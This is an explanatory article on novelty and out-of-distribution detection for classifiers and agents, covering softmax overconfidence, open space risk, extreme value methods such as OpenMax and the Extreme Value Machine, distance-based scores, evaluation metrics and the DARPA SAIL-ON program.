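# Novelty detection for AI agents: open-set recognition, out-of-distribution detection and the DARPA SAIL-ON trials

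## Closed worlds, open worlds and what counts as novel

Novelty detection is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning system to signal when an input is unlike the examples it learned from. Good test results give people reason to trust a system on more examples of the same kind. They don't justify that trust on other inputs, where the system's output may look no different. Safety is the usual motive for the research. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters objects its training didn't cover.

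Most research on novelty detection deals with image classifiers and goes by several overlapping names, including open-set recognition, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and anomaly detection. Other work deals with agents, which are programs that act in an environment over many steps. Much of that work came out of SAIL-ON, a program of blind trials that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023.

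### A classifier that cannot decline to answer

A neural network trained only on photographs of cats and dogs will label an airplane "cat" or "dog", because it has no other labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and add that the network may give the wrong answer with high confidence if the airplane shares some of the features that separate cats from dogs.

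The answer takes shape in three steps. The network's layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which training has tuned to help separate the known classes. The last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, and researchers call these raw scores logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit for class i, its probability is

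p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the known classes. A photograph of a dog might produce logits of 5 for dog and 2 for cat, and softmax then gives dog a probability of about 0.95. An airplane might produce 1 for dog and −2 for cat, much weaker scores for both. Softmax again gives dog 0.95, because only the gap between the logits affects the result.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

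The design relies on the closed-world assumption. (In logic, the same phrase means the rule that anything not known to be true counts as false.) *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) describes it as the assumption that the designers know every category in advance. The survey by Yang and colleagues uses a stricter version, in which test inputs are drawn independently from the same probability distribution as the training data. The stricter version fails more often. A fox violates both versions if the designers didn't include foxes as a category, while a cat photographed at night violates only the stricter one if the training pictures all showed animals in daylight.

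*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) explains that softmax divides the whole space of possible inputs among a fixed set of classes, including huge regions far from any training example. So when Bendale and Boult showed a network a picture of rocks, a category it had never learned, the network labelled it a baseball. They object to adding an "other" class filled with miscellaneous pictures because nobody can collect examples of everything unknown. *Learning and the Unknown* agrees that such a class is not enough, and argues that the system also can't rely on rejecting uncertain answers, since it may be confident in its answer to an unknown input.

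### New classes and new appearances

For a network trained only on cats and dogs, the fox and the airplane are examples of semantic shift, in which inputs come from classes absent from the training set. The night-time cat is an example of covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as with a blurred dog or a cartoon cat. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) define both formally in *ImageNet-OOD*. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the relation between an image and its label, P(y|x), does not. Under semantic shift, the new labels had probability zero in training.

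The distinction matters because the two usually call for opposite responses. The classifier should reject the airplane but still call the blurred dog a dog. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) insist on the latter in *OpenOOD v1.5*, and therefore count such images as in-distribution even though the pixels come from a different distribution. The survey by Yang and colleagues mentions exceptions in medical imaging, where designers may want a model to answer only on inputs exactly like its training data, and in game-playing agents built for one environment. In those cases, a change of appearance alone can be enough reason to reject an input.

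The line between the shifts is not always clear. If the engineers had trained their network on dogs and vehicles, it might in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as a new class, or as an animal that looks a little different from the training animals. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky raise this case and conclude that the answer depends on the boundary the network has learned, which its list of labels does not determine.

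Researchers also grade novel inputs by how far they lie from the known classes. For the cat-and-dog network, a fox is near-OOD and an airplane is far-OOD. Definitions of these terms vary. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors, near-OOD test sets differ from the training data only by semantic shift, while far-OOD sets add an obvious covariate shift. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5*, groups test sets by content for small image collections. For ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Zhang and colleagues found closeness of meaning too hard to define, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K partly because of how the sets were sorted.

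A worse problem is that many benchmarks mix the two shifts. They usually treat one dataset as familiar and another as novel, and *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that this can introduce covariate shift by accident. The second dataset may have come from different cameras or websites, and a detector can then score well by responding to the change of source rather than to the new classes.

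Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built their dataset to find out how much this matters. They took 31,807 images in 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also contains ImageNet-1K, so that the new and known classes shared a collection process. They spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand to exclude ambiguous ones. They then compared these images with artistic renderings of known classes that were about as visually distant from the training set. Modern detectors responded more strongly to the renderings. When the researchers zoomed in on an ostrich in one image, the classifier's answer did not change, but the image's familiarity ranking fell by 38.4% and 39.6% on two detectors. For the cat-and-dog network, this would mean that a detector flags a cartoon cat more readily than a fox, which is the opposite of what is needed for most purposes.

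### Neighbouring problems

An open-set recogniser for cats and dogs has three possible outputs: cat, dog, or neither. It must label the known classes accurately and reject everything else. Mainstream OOD detection sets the same task for a classifier, and Yang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to habit in their survey. Open-set researchers split one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers use entire other datasets as the unknowns. Open-set researchers also discourage training on extra data, which OOD researchers allow.

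Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection have since largely merged. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, searched the leading venues up to June 2024 for work using models trained jointly on images and text, and found no papers on open-set recognition. They also report that such models have changed what "out of distribution" means. CLIP, the model used most in this work, was trained on a huge number of captioned images, so an airplane is unlikely to be new to it. If a user asks CLIP to sort pictures into cats and dogs, an airplane still counts as OOD because it is not one of the user's classes. The detector therefore checks only whether an image belongs to a listed class, and its result doesn't indicate whether CLIP saw similar images in training.

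Another proposal defines an input as OOD when the model misclassifies it, whatever the input's class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this failure detection. Under this definition, a cartoon cat that the network labels correctly is in-distribution, while an ordinary photograph of a dog that it mistakes for a cat is OOD. This is arguably closer to what a safety engineer wants, but they report that no modern detector does better at it than simply using the highest softmax probability.

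Anomaly detection looks for any departure from what is normal, without sorting the normal items into classes. It is typically used to inspect products on an assembly line. Li and colleagues point out that an anomaly can occur without any change of distribution. If one cat in several thousand is hairless, a hairless cat is unusual but still belongs to a sparse region of the training distribution. Novelty detection also has a narrower sense in this literature, which is searching for new classes to learn. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes open-set recognition from open-world learning. If foxes are not among the known classes, an open-set recogniser keeps rejecting them, while an open-world learner collects the rejected foxes, groups them and adds a class.

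All of these tasks involve judging inputs one at a time. Gradual drift is a slow change in the whole stream, such as when a camera lens gets dirty or the seasons alter the light. No single picture shows the change, so a detector has to compare pictures from different periods. Because drift is slow, developers have time to collect new data and retrain.

Novelty in the SAIL-ON sense is a sudden, unannounced and lasting change that violates an assumption in an agent's model of its world. For example, the cat-and-dog network might control a gate at an animal shelter, sending cats to the left-hand pen and dogs to the right. If the staff swap the pens one morning, an image detector has nothing to flag because the pictures are as familiar as before, yet the system now sends every animal to the wrong pen. An acting agent therefore has to do more than a classifier does. It has to notice the change,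 cope with it and carry on with its task. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Introduction to open-world AI* that the agent must also do this by itself and with little experience of the new conditions, because retraining from scratch would take too long.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Every detector has a score S(x) for how unfamiliar the input x looks and a threshold λ, and it raises an alarm when S(x) ≥ λ. One of the simplest scores is one minus the highest softmax probability. Detection methods differ mainly in how they compute S. The people who have to deal with the alarms choose λ.

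Ten inputs to the cat-and-dog network, with invented scores, show how researchers grade a detector.

| Input | Truth | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, ordinary photo | familiar | 0.05 |
| Dog, ordinary photo | familiar | 0.10 |
| Fox | novel | 0.20 |
| Cat seen from behind | familiar | 0.25 |
| Rabbit | novel | 0.35 |
| Blurred dog | familiar | 0.40 |
| Cartoon cat | familiar | 0.70 |
| Truck | novel | 0.75 |
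| Airplane | novel | 0.85 |
| Random noise | novel | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags three of the five novel inputs (the truck, the airplane and the noise), so its true positive rate is 60%. It also flags one of the five familiar inputs, the cartoon cat, so its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 makes it flag the rabbit as well, which raises the true positive rate to 80%, but it also flags the blurred dog, which raises the false positive rate to 40%. No threshold separates the two groups, because the fox, which is novel, scores lower than three of the familiar pictures.

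Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. Five novel and five familiar inputs make 25 pairs. Among the novel inputs, the fox outscores two familiar pictures, the rabbit outscores three, and the truck, the airplane and the noise each outscore all five. The novel input therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

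A detector's measured performance depends on which novel inputs it is tested on. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported results for a standard network with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data. Using the highest softmax probability as the detection score gave an AUROC of 0.76 on near-OOD inputs and 0.85 on far-OOD inputs. ASH, which trims the network's internal activations before scoring, raised the far-OOD figure to 0.96 but the near-OOD figure only to 0.78.

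An AUROC averages over all thresholds, including some that no operator would choose, and does not reflect how rare novel inputs are. A second common measure is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of novel inputs. With only five novel inputs, 95% means all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.20 to catch the fox. Three of the five familiar pictures then set off alarms, a false positive rate of 60%, which is poor even though the detector's AUROC of 0.80 seemed respectable. This measure also requires novel examples to set the threshold, which testers have but operators of deployed systems mostly do not.

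Papers differ in which inputs they count as positive, so readers have to check. Zhang and colleagues count the novel ones, so a false positive is a false alarm. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count the familiar ones. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and their false positive rate is the share of novel inputs that also pass and are therefore missed. In one test, they report cutting this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. For the ten inputs above, their convention puts the threshold just over 0.70 so that the cartoon cat passes. The fox and the rabbit pass too, which gives the same detector a false positive rate of 40% instead of 60%. The AUROC does not depend on which group counts as positive because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the scores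 leaves it unchanged.

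## Classifiers that can answer "none of these"

A threshold on the highest softmax probability catches inputs that fall between the known classes, where the scores are close together. It is much less effective at catching inputs that lie far from all the known classes. Open-set researchers therefore first asked how much of the space of possible inputs a classifier assigns to each class, and then built classifiers that assign less.

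### Open space risk

Suppose a network describes each photograph with only two features, so that every photograph is a point on a plane. The training cats form a cluster on the left and the dogs a cluster on the right. A linear classifier separates them with a straight line. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) discusses the support vector machine, which places the line so as to leave the widest possible gap to the nearest points. This is a sensible way to divide the space between the clusters, but the classifier labels everything to the right of the line "dog". That region is half of an infinite plane, and nearly all of it is far from any dog in the training data.

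Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the training data open space. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f(x) dx

where O is the open space and S_o is a large ball that contains both O and the positive training examples. In words, it is the fraction of the territory labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog.

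If the training dots all fit in a circle of radius 1 cm, and the line runs roughly through its centre, then the region labelled "dog" covers about half of that circle and half of any larger one around it. The risk is 1 − (1/10)² = 0.99 within a circle of radius 10 cm, and 0.9999 within one of radius 1 m. With d features instead of two, the exponent becomes d, so the risk approaches 1 even faster.

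A classifier that rejects everything labels no open space at all, but it is useless. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as a trade-off, in which training looks for the function f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ_r R_E(f)

Here R_E is the empirical risk, or the error on the training data, and the constant λ_r sets its weight relative to open space risk.

Their own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, draws a second line parallel to the first on the far side of the dogs, so that "dog" becomes a strip, and then shifts both lines to balance the two risks. The strip is still infinitely long, so its risk would also approach 1 by the ratio above, which compares open territory with labelled territory. They instead give it a risk of zero in the limit because it fills a vanishing share of an ever larger ball. Limiting a class properly requires a boundary that encloses it on all sides.

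The same paper proposes a measure of how hard an open-set problem is, called openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. A cat-and-dog classifier tested only on cats and dogs has an openness of 0. Adding three unknown classes to the test raises it to 0.24, and adding 98 raises it to 0.80. The formula only counts classes, which turned out to be a weakness, because a cat-and-dog classifier can reject a hundred kinds of vehicle more easily than one fox. When Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested ImageNet classifiers on 10,000 unknown classes instead of 1,000, the AUROC fell by only about 0.6%. Choosing unknown classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered it by 5 to 6%.

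### The statistics of extremes

To close a boundary around a class, a designer needs a rule for how far an input can be from the known examples and still belong. The rule depends on the most unusual members of the class rather than the average ones, so it draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (Sagar, Subhash and colleagues, 2024) traces the theory to Leonard Tippett, who worked for the British Cotton Industry Research Association and noticed that the strength of a cotton thread depends on its weakest fibre. Tippett and the statistician R. A. Fisher worked out which distributions such extremes can follow.

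Their theorem resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws tend towards a bell curve almost regardless of what one draws from. Take n independent draws from one distribution and let M_n be the largest. As n grows, M_n creeps upward, so one has to subtract a shift b_n and divide by a scale a_n to keep it in view. If the rescaled maximum settles down to a limiting distribution G,

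P((M_n − b_n)/a_n ≤ z) → G(z),

and G is not concentrated on a single point, then G belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull.

There are so few families because the limiting distribution must meet a consistency requirement. If 1,000 draws are split into ten batches of 100, the largest draw overall is also the largest of the ten batch maxima. So if maxima have a limiting distribution, the largest of several draws from it must follow the same distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Only the three families have this property, and the upper tail of the original distribution determines which one applies. Tails in which huge values stay fairly common lead to the Fréchet, thinner tails such as the bell curve's lead to the Gumbel, and quantities with a hard upper limit typically lead to the reversed Weibull. Smallest values follow the same rules with the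 signs flipped, which turns the reversed Weibull into the ordinary Weibull.

A distance has a hard limit, because it can't be less than zero. Pick a spot inside the dog cluster and ask how far away the nearest of n training dots will be. The chance that any one dot lands within a short distance r of the spot is proportional to the area of a circle of radius r, so it is cr² for some constant c. All n dots miss the circle with probability (1 − cr²)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−ncr²) when n is large. With d features the area becomes a d-dimensional volume and r² becomes r^d. Either way the result has the Weibull form

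P(nearest distance > r) = exp(−(r/λ)^κ)

with a scale λ, which says how large the distances typically are, and a shape κ, which says how sharply the probability drops.

Sagar and colleagues point out that most of the theory's results assume independent draws, and that all of them describe what happens as the sample size grows without limit, so they may be inaccurate for small samples.

### OpenMax

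Bendale and Boult applied this approach to deep networks with OpenMax, which can replace the softmax function in a network after training. OpenMax starts from all the logits that an image produces, which Bendale and Boult treat as a pattern of related classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces high scores for other sharks, moderate scores for whales and almost nothing for baseballs. An image of something else may score high for "hammerhead" without matching the rest of that pattern.

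The preparation takes three steps for each known class j:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. Average their lists of logits to get the class mean μ_j.
3. Measure how far each kept image lies from μ_j, and fit a Weibull curve to the largest of these distances (Bendale and Boult used the largest 20).

The fitted curve gives the probability that a distance d is too large for a member of the class:

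W_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j)

where τ_j is a shift, and W_j is zero for distances below it.

For a new input, OpenMax ranks the known classes by logit and revises the scores of the top α. The class with rank i keeps a fraction of its logit v_i equal to

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · W_i(d_i)

where d_i is the input's distance from that class's mean. (The algorithm as printed in the paper has the exponential term alone in place of W_i, which would penalise the most typical inputs. The text beside it describes the cumulative probability used here.) Whatever the known classes lose goes to a new class, "unknown", whose score is the sum of v_i(1 − ω_i). OpenMax then applies softmax to the enlarged list. It rejects the input if "unknown" comes out on top, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

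This example uses invented numbers for a network with three classes: cat, dog and horse. The mean logits, in that order, are (9, 4, 1) for cats and (4, 9, 2) for dogs. Both classes have τ = 2, λ = 1.5 and κ = 2, and α is 3. A picture of an airplane produces the logits (2, 5, 1), so softmax classifies it as a dog with probability 0.94.

The airplane's distance from the dog mean is √(2² + 4² + 1²) = 4.58, for which the Weibull curve gives 0.95. Dog ranks first, so its logit falls by two thirds of 0.95, or 63%, from 5 to 1.84. Cat ranks second, and the airplane is so far from the cat mean that the curve gives almost exactly 1, so cat's logit falls by a third, from 2 to 1.33. Horse ranks third and keeps its logit of 1, because the factor (α − i)/α is zero. The score for "unknown" is the sum of the amounts removed, 3.16 from dog and 0.67 from cat, which is 3.83. Softmax over the four scores gives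 "unknown" a probability of 0.78 and dog 0.11.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Distance from dog mean | Softmax: dog | OpenMax: dog | OpenMax: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 4, 8, 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Fox | 5, 7, 2 | 2.24 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| Airplane | 2, 5, 1 | 4.58 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

OpenMax accepts the fox as a dog because its logits are so similar to a dog's that the distance barely exceeds the shift. The network even becomes more confident than before, since OpenMax mainly lowers the score for cat. Bendale and Boult expect OpenMax to miss unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones. They kept the probability threshold partly for this reason, although no reasonable threshold would reject this fox.

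Their test used AlexNet, an early image network, and 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 known ImageNet categories, 15,000 from 360 categories the network had not learned, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people can't recognize but networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the plain network. It did especially well on the fooling images, because whoever generates such an image raises one class's score without reproducing the scores of all the related classes.

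OpenMax fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances. Distances can't fall below zero, which explains why the smallest ones follow a Weibull curve but doesn't explain how the largest are distributed. Bendale and Boult take the Weibull form from earlier work on recognition scores, so it is better regarded as a flexible curve with some empirical support than as a consequence of the theorem.

### The Extreme Value Machine

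The Extreme Value Machine, or EVM, does use smallest distances. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, dropped the class mean and gave every training point its own boundary. For a training dog x_i, they find the nearest training points of other classes and halve the distances to them. Each half-distance is an estimate of where the border between dogs and the rest would run. They fit a Weibull curve to these values and turn it into the probability that a new input x' falls inside the border:

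Ψ(x_i, x') = exp(−(‖x_i − x'‖/λ_i)^κ_i)

Suppose the nearest cats lie at distances of 4, 5 and 6 from this dog, so the half-distances are 2, 2.5 and 3, and the fit gives λ = 2.6 and κ = 5. An input at distance 1 from the dog gets a probability of 0.99, an input at 2.6 gets 0.37, and an input at 4 gets 0.0002. The input's probability for the class "dog" is the highest value that any training dog gives. If no class's probability reaches a threshold δ, the classifier answers "unknown".

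Storing a curve for every training point takes a lot of memory, so the EVM discards points that another point of the same class covers with a probability of at least 0.5. In the first round of an ImageNet experiment with 50 classes, this left 16,309 of 64,817 points. Adding classes later is also easy, because a new class requires only new curves and some updates to old ones. SAIL-ON researchers later used Weibull tails in an agent for a control task.

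On a standard test with 15 known letters of the alphabet and up to 11 unknown ones, the EVM roughly matched the best existing method while storing far fewer points.

### Where the tail begins, and what distances can mislead about

The theorem describes extreme values, but Rudd and colleagues admit that it offers no principled way to choose how many of the observed values to count as extreme. They report that most of the variation in their method's performance depends on this number, the tail size. They chose it by hiding some of the training classes and checking which tail size rejected them best. For the letters, this gave a tail of 75 points, 0.5% of the training set. For ImageNet it gave 33,998, about half of the training set, and a curve fitted to that much of the data has little to do with a theorem about extremes. They argue that the two tail sizes agree once divided by the number of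 features and classes, but they found this pattern afterwards and in only two cases.

In OpenMax, the tail size works in practice like a second threshold. Bendale and Boult found that increasing it made the network reject more unknown and fooling images, but also more images it should have accepted. Beyond a tail size of 20, the overall result got worse.

Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, criticise the EVM on statistical grounds. The method assumes that distances between classes can shrink to zero, which is false if, for example, there is a clear gap between cats and dogs. It also fits the several smallest distances with a distribution meant for the single smallest, when it should use the generalised Pareto distribution. Finally, its threshold δ does not correspond to any chosen rate of false alarms.

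Vignotto and Engelke's most important objection is that the EVM draws a wide border around any class that is far from the other known classes. If the nearest cats and horses are 100 units away from the dogs, the border around the dogs runs about 50 units out, and a tight cluster of foxes 20 units away falls inside it. But the distance from dogs to horses gives no information about where foxes will be. They built a simple test with three known classes and a well-separated fourth that was nearer to one of them than the known classes were to each other. The EVM's AUROC was only 0.853, even though the fourth class is easy to distinguish by eye.

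They proposed two alternatives that treat all known data as one class and ignore the distances between classes. The GEV classifier is named after the generalised extreme value distribution, which unites the three families. It measures the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour and fits a reversed Weibull to the negated distances. It rejects a new input if the nearest training point is improbably far away. The designer sets only the acceptable rate of false alarms.

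The GPD classifier, named after the generalised Pareto distribution, looks at how the distances to the k nearest training points grow. It computes

ξ = (1/k) Σ log(d_i / d_{k+1})

where d_i is the distance to the i-th nearest point. For an input inside the cloud of known data, ξ tends to −1/p, where p is the number of features. For an input outside the cloud, it tends to 0. With two features, an input in the middle of the dogs might have its five nearest neighbours at distances 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and 2.24, which gives ξ = −0.41, not far from −0.5. An input well outside might have them at 10, 10.4, 10.7, 11 and 11.2, which gives −0.06. Seen from outside, all the nearest points are about equally far away. A second check rejects inputs that pass the first but lie where the known data are very sparse. To set both thresholds, Vignotto and Engelke treat each training point in turn as if it were new.

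On the simple test, the GPD and GEV classifiers scored 0.997 and 0.999. On the letters, the GPD classifier did best and the GEV classifier was competitive with the EVM. On medical records, with healthy patients as the known class and thyroid patients as the unknown one, the GPD and GEV classifiers scored 0.931 and 0.897, against 0.912 for an established one-class method. These three problems have 2, 16 and 21 features, respectively. The EVM's ImageNet experiment used 4,096 features, a setting in which the GPD classifier would have to distinguish −1/4096 from 0. Vignotto and Engelke rescale the statistic to make this easier, but they left tests on image features for future work.

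All these methods also depend on the features the network has learned. Rudd and colleagues found that straight-line distance worked poorly for the EVM on ImageNet features, and switched to comparing angles. More fundamentally, Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but they measured that risk in the space of the network's own scores, where foxes may overlap with dogs. Jafarzadeh and colleagues show that when a network scales its features to a fixed length, which is common, almost any classifier can meet the formal requirement, because no feature can be far away. They consider overlap between known and unknown classes at least as serious a problem as distance. The original definition therefore covers unknowns that are far from the known classes, like the airplane, but not those that overlap with them, like the fox. Later proofs set limits on how well any detector trained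 only on known data can handle such overlap.

Features can overlap for reasons that have little to do with the objects. For example, a network that has mostly seen dogs on grass may treat grass as part of being a dog. *BackMix* (2025) reports that classifiers learn links between objects and their usual backgrounds, and that breaking these links during training improves the rejection of unknown classes. Training can also create overlap while improving ordinary accuracy. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) studies encrypted internet traffic, where the classes are applications and some are new. Rejecting by distance let through clearly fewer unknown applications than thresholding softmax, but training that pushes the known classes apart spreads them over more of the feature space, so an unknown application is more likely to land near one of them.

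### Training with an "unknown" class

If the features are the problem, an obvious remedy is to change the training. Nobody can collect examples of everything unknown, but a network trained on examples of some unknown things might learn to recognise others.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three selections of ImageNet classes. Each selection had known classes, "negative" classes used in training as examples of what to reject, and unknown classes that appeared only in the test. The paper compared three ways of training. The first used only the known classes. The second added a "garbage" output and trained the network to choose it for negatives, with weights to stop the numerous negatives from dominating. The third, the entropic open-set loss, added no output and instead trained the network to spread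 its probability evenly over the known classes for each negative. A network that knows only cats and dogs should then give a picture of a truck a probability of 0.5 for each.

They then applied OpenMax, the EVM and other methods on top of each network. The entropic loss improved almost all of them, which fits the view that these methods can't separate known and unknown classes whose features already overlap. But most of the combinations worked well only on new pictures of the negative classes, and tended to do poorly on classes absent from training, especially in the harder selections. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found something similar for Outlier Exposure, which also trains a network to give even probabilities on a collection of extra images. It was the best method on the standard small benchmarks but struggled on large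 ones. Training on negative examples seems to help a network reject those examples and close relatives much more than it helps the network reject unknown classes in general.

### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

By 2021, researchers had published many specialised open-set methods and reported that most of them greatly outperformed thresholding softmax. Vaze and colleagues suspected that the baseline looked weak because its network was badly trained, so they trained it for longer, with more varied images and better learning schedules. They also replaced the highest softmax probability with the highest logit, which preserves the overall strength of the network's scores. That strength tends to be lower for unknown inputs than for known ones.

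Better training raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.577 to 0.830 on TinyImageNet, a small collection with 20 known and 180 unknown classes. The best specialised methods had scored 0.793 and 0.782. The improved baseline beat the existing record on four of six benchmarks. When Vaze and colleagues trained one of the leading specialised methods the same way, the average difference between it and the baseline nearly disappeared.

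They also found that classifiers with higher accuracy on the known classes tended to have higher AUROC on unknown ones. The correlation was 0.95 across methods and small benchmarks. On ImageNet, across different network designs, it was 0.88 for unknown classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for distant ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99. Their explanation is that a better-trained classifier has more accurate confidence, so its low confidence is a better sign that something is wrong. But that argument covers inputs from the known classes, and extending it to unknown classes such as foxes requires a further assumption.

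The finding encouraged people to expect that detection would improve automatically as classifiers did. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested that expectation on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different recipes. They ran 21 detectors on each version and averaged the results over eight sets of novel images. Among versions no more accurate than the standard recipe's 76.19%, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Most of these versions had undergone adversarial training, which hardens a network against tampered images but lowers its accuracy. Among versions more accurate than the standard recipe, the correlation was −0.08, which is almost no relation.

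The two results are compatible because Vaze and colleagues compared networks of different sizes and designs on ImageNet, while Krumpl and colleagues held the design fixed and varied only the training. A more capable network may well detect more novel inputs, but a training recipe that raises accuracy need not improve detection. Some popular recipes blend pairs of training images, and Krumpl and colleagues found that these compress the features and increase the overlap between familiar and novel inputs. The effect varied by detector, and some that adjust the network's internal activations performed much worse while others hardly changed.

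Classifiers built on stronger pretrained networks can still mistake unknown inputs for known classes with high confidence. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measured the share of unknown inputs that a system accepts among those its classifier labels with at least 90% confidence. They trained classifiers on 50 types of aircraft and used 50 other types as unknowns. Switching from ResNet-50 to DINOv2, a much stronger image network, raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%. It also raised the share of high-confidence unknowns accepted from 48% to 87%, though this second comparison is rough because each network has its own set of high-confidence unknowns and its own threshold.

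Chen and colleagues address this by checking whether there is enough evidence for the winning class, for example whether the input's nearest neighbours belong to that class and whether the next-best class fits almost as well. Their method flags an input that fails any one check, and it also measures how far the input departs from the overall pattern of known features. On the aircraft, it cut the share of high-confidence unknowns accepted to 7%, but it also rejected 70% of the known aircraft. When Chen and colleagues set the other methods to reject just as many known inputs, their own method still accepted the fewest high-confidence unknowns.

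The choice of network still matters a great deal. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) describes a system that identifies individual dwarf statues from photographs by finding the most similar one in a reference set, and tests it on statues missing from the set. With the threshold set to accept 90% of known statues, the system wrongly named 67.4% of unknown ones using CLIP's features, 38.3% using DINOv2's and 21.6% using DINOv3's. Setting the threshold on the gap between the best match and the runner-up lowered the error further, because an unknown statue often resembles several known ones about equally.

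## Distance from the training data

OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine fit a curve to distances and use it to calculate a probability. Simpler detectors use the distance between an input's features and those of the training images directly as the novelty score. Most of these detectors work on a trained network without retraining it, and they need no examples of novel inputs.

### The Mahalanobis score

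The plain distance from an input to a class mean ignores the shape of the class. If dogs vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, a given distance means little in the first direction and a great deal in the second. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, allowed for this by treating each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points. They compute the mean μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all of them, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how far they vary together. For an input with features f(x), the score is

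S(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in directions where familiar images vary widely and more weight where they vary little.

Suppose a network has two features, with the mean dog at (10, 4) and the mean cat at (2, 12). Within each class, each feature has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so the two tend to rise and fall together. Input A lies at (13, 7) and input B at (13, 1), both a Euclidean distance of 4.24 from the mean dog. A scores 2 and B scores 18. B's score is higher because one of its features is above the dog mean and the other is below, which is rarer than both being above. If dogs follow a Gaussian distribution, 37% of them score higher than A, but only about one in 8,000 scores higher than B.

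Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian by its connection with softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. This is because the expanded squared distance contains a term, f(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x), that is the same for every class and cancels when softmax compares them. The Mahalanobis score keeps this term, so it can be used to detect inputs that are far from all the classes. The converse does not hold, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that are not Gaussian.

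Most papers on these methods report a miss rate, the share of novel inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. In a 2018 test, the familiar data were small photographs in ten categories and the novel data were pictures of house numbers. The miss rate was 68% for the highest softmax probability and 45% for the Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues reduced the Mahalanobis score's miss rate to 4% by slightly altering each input before scoring it and combining scores from several layers of the network.

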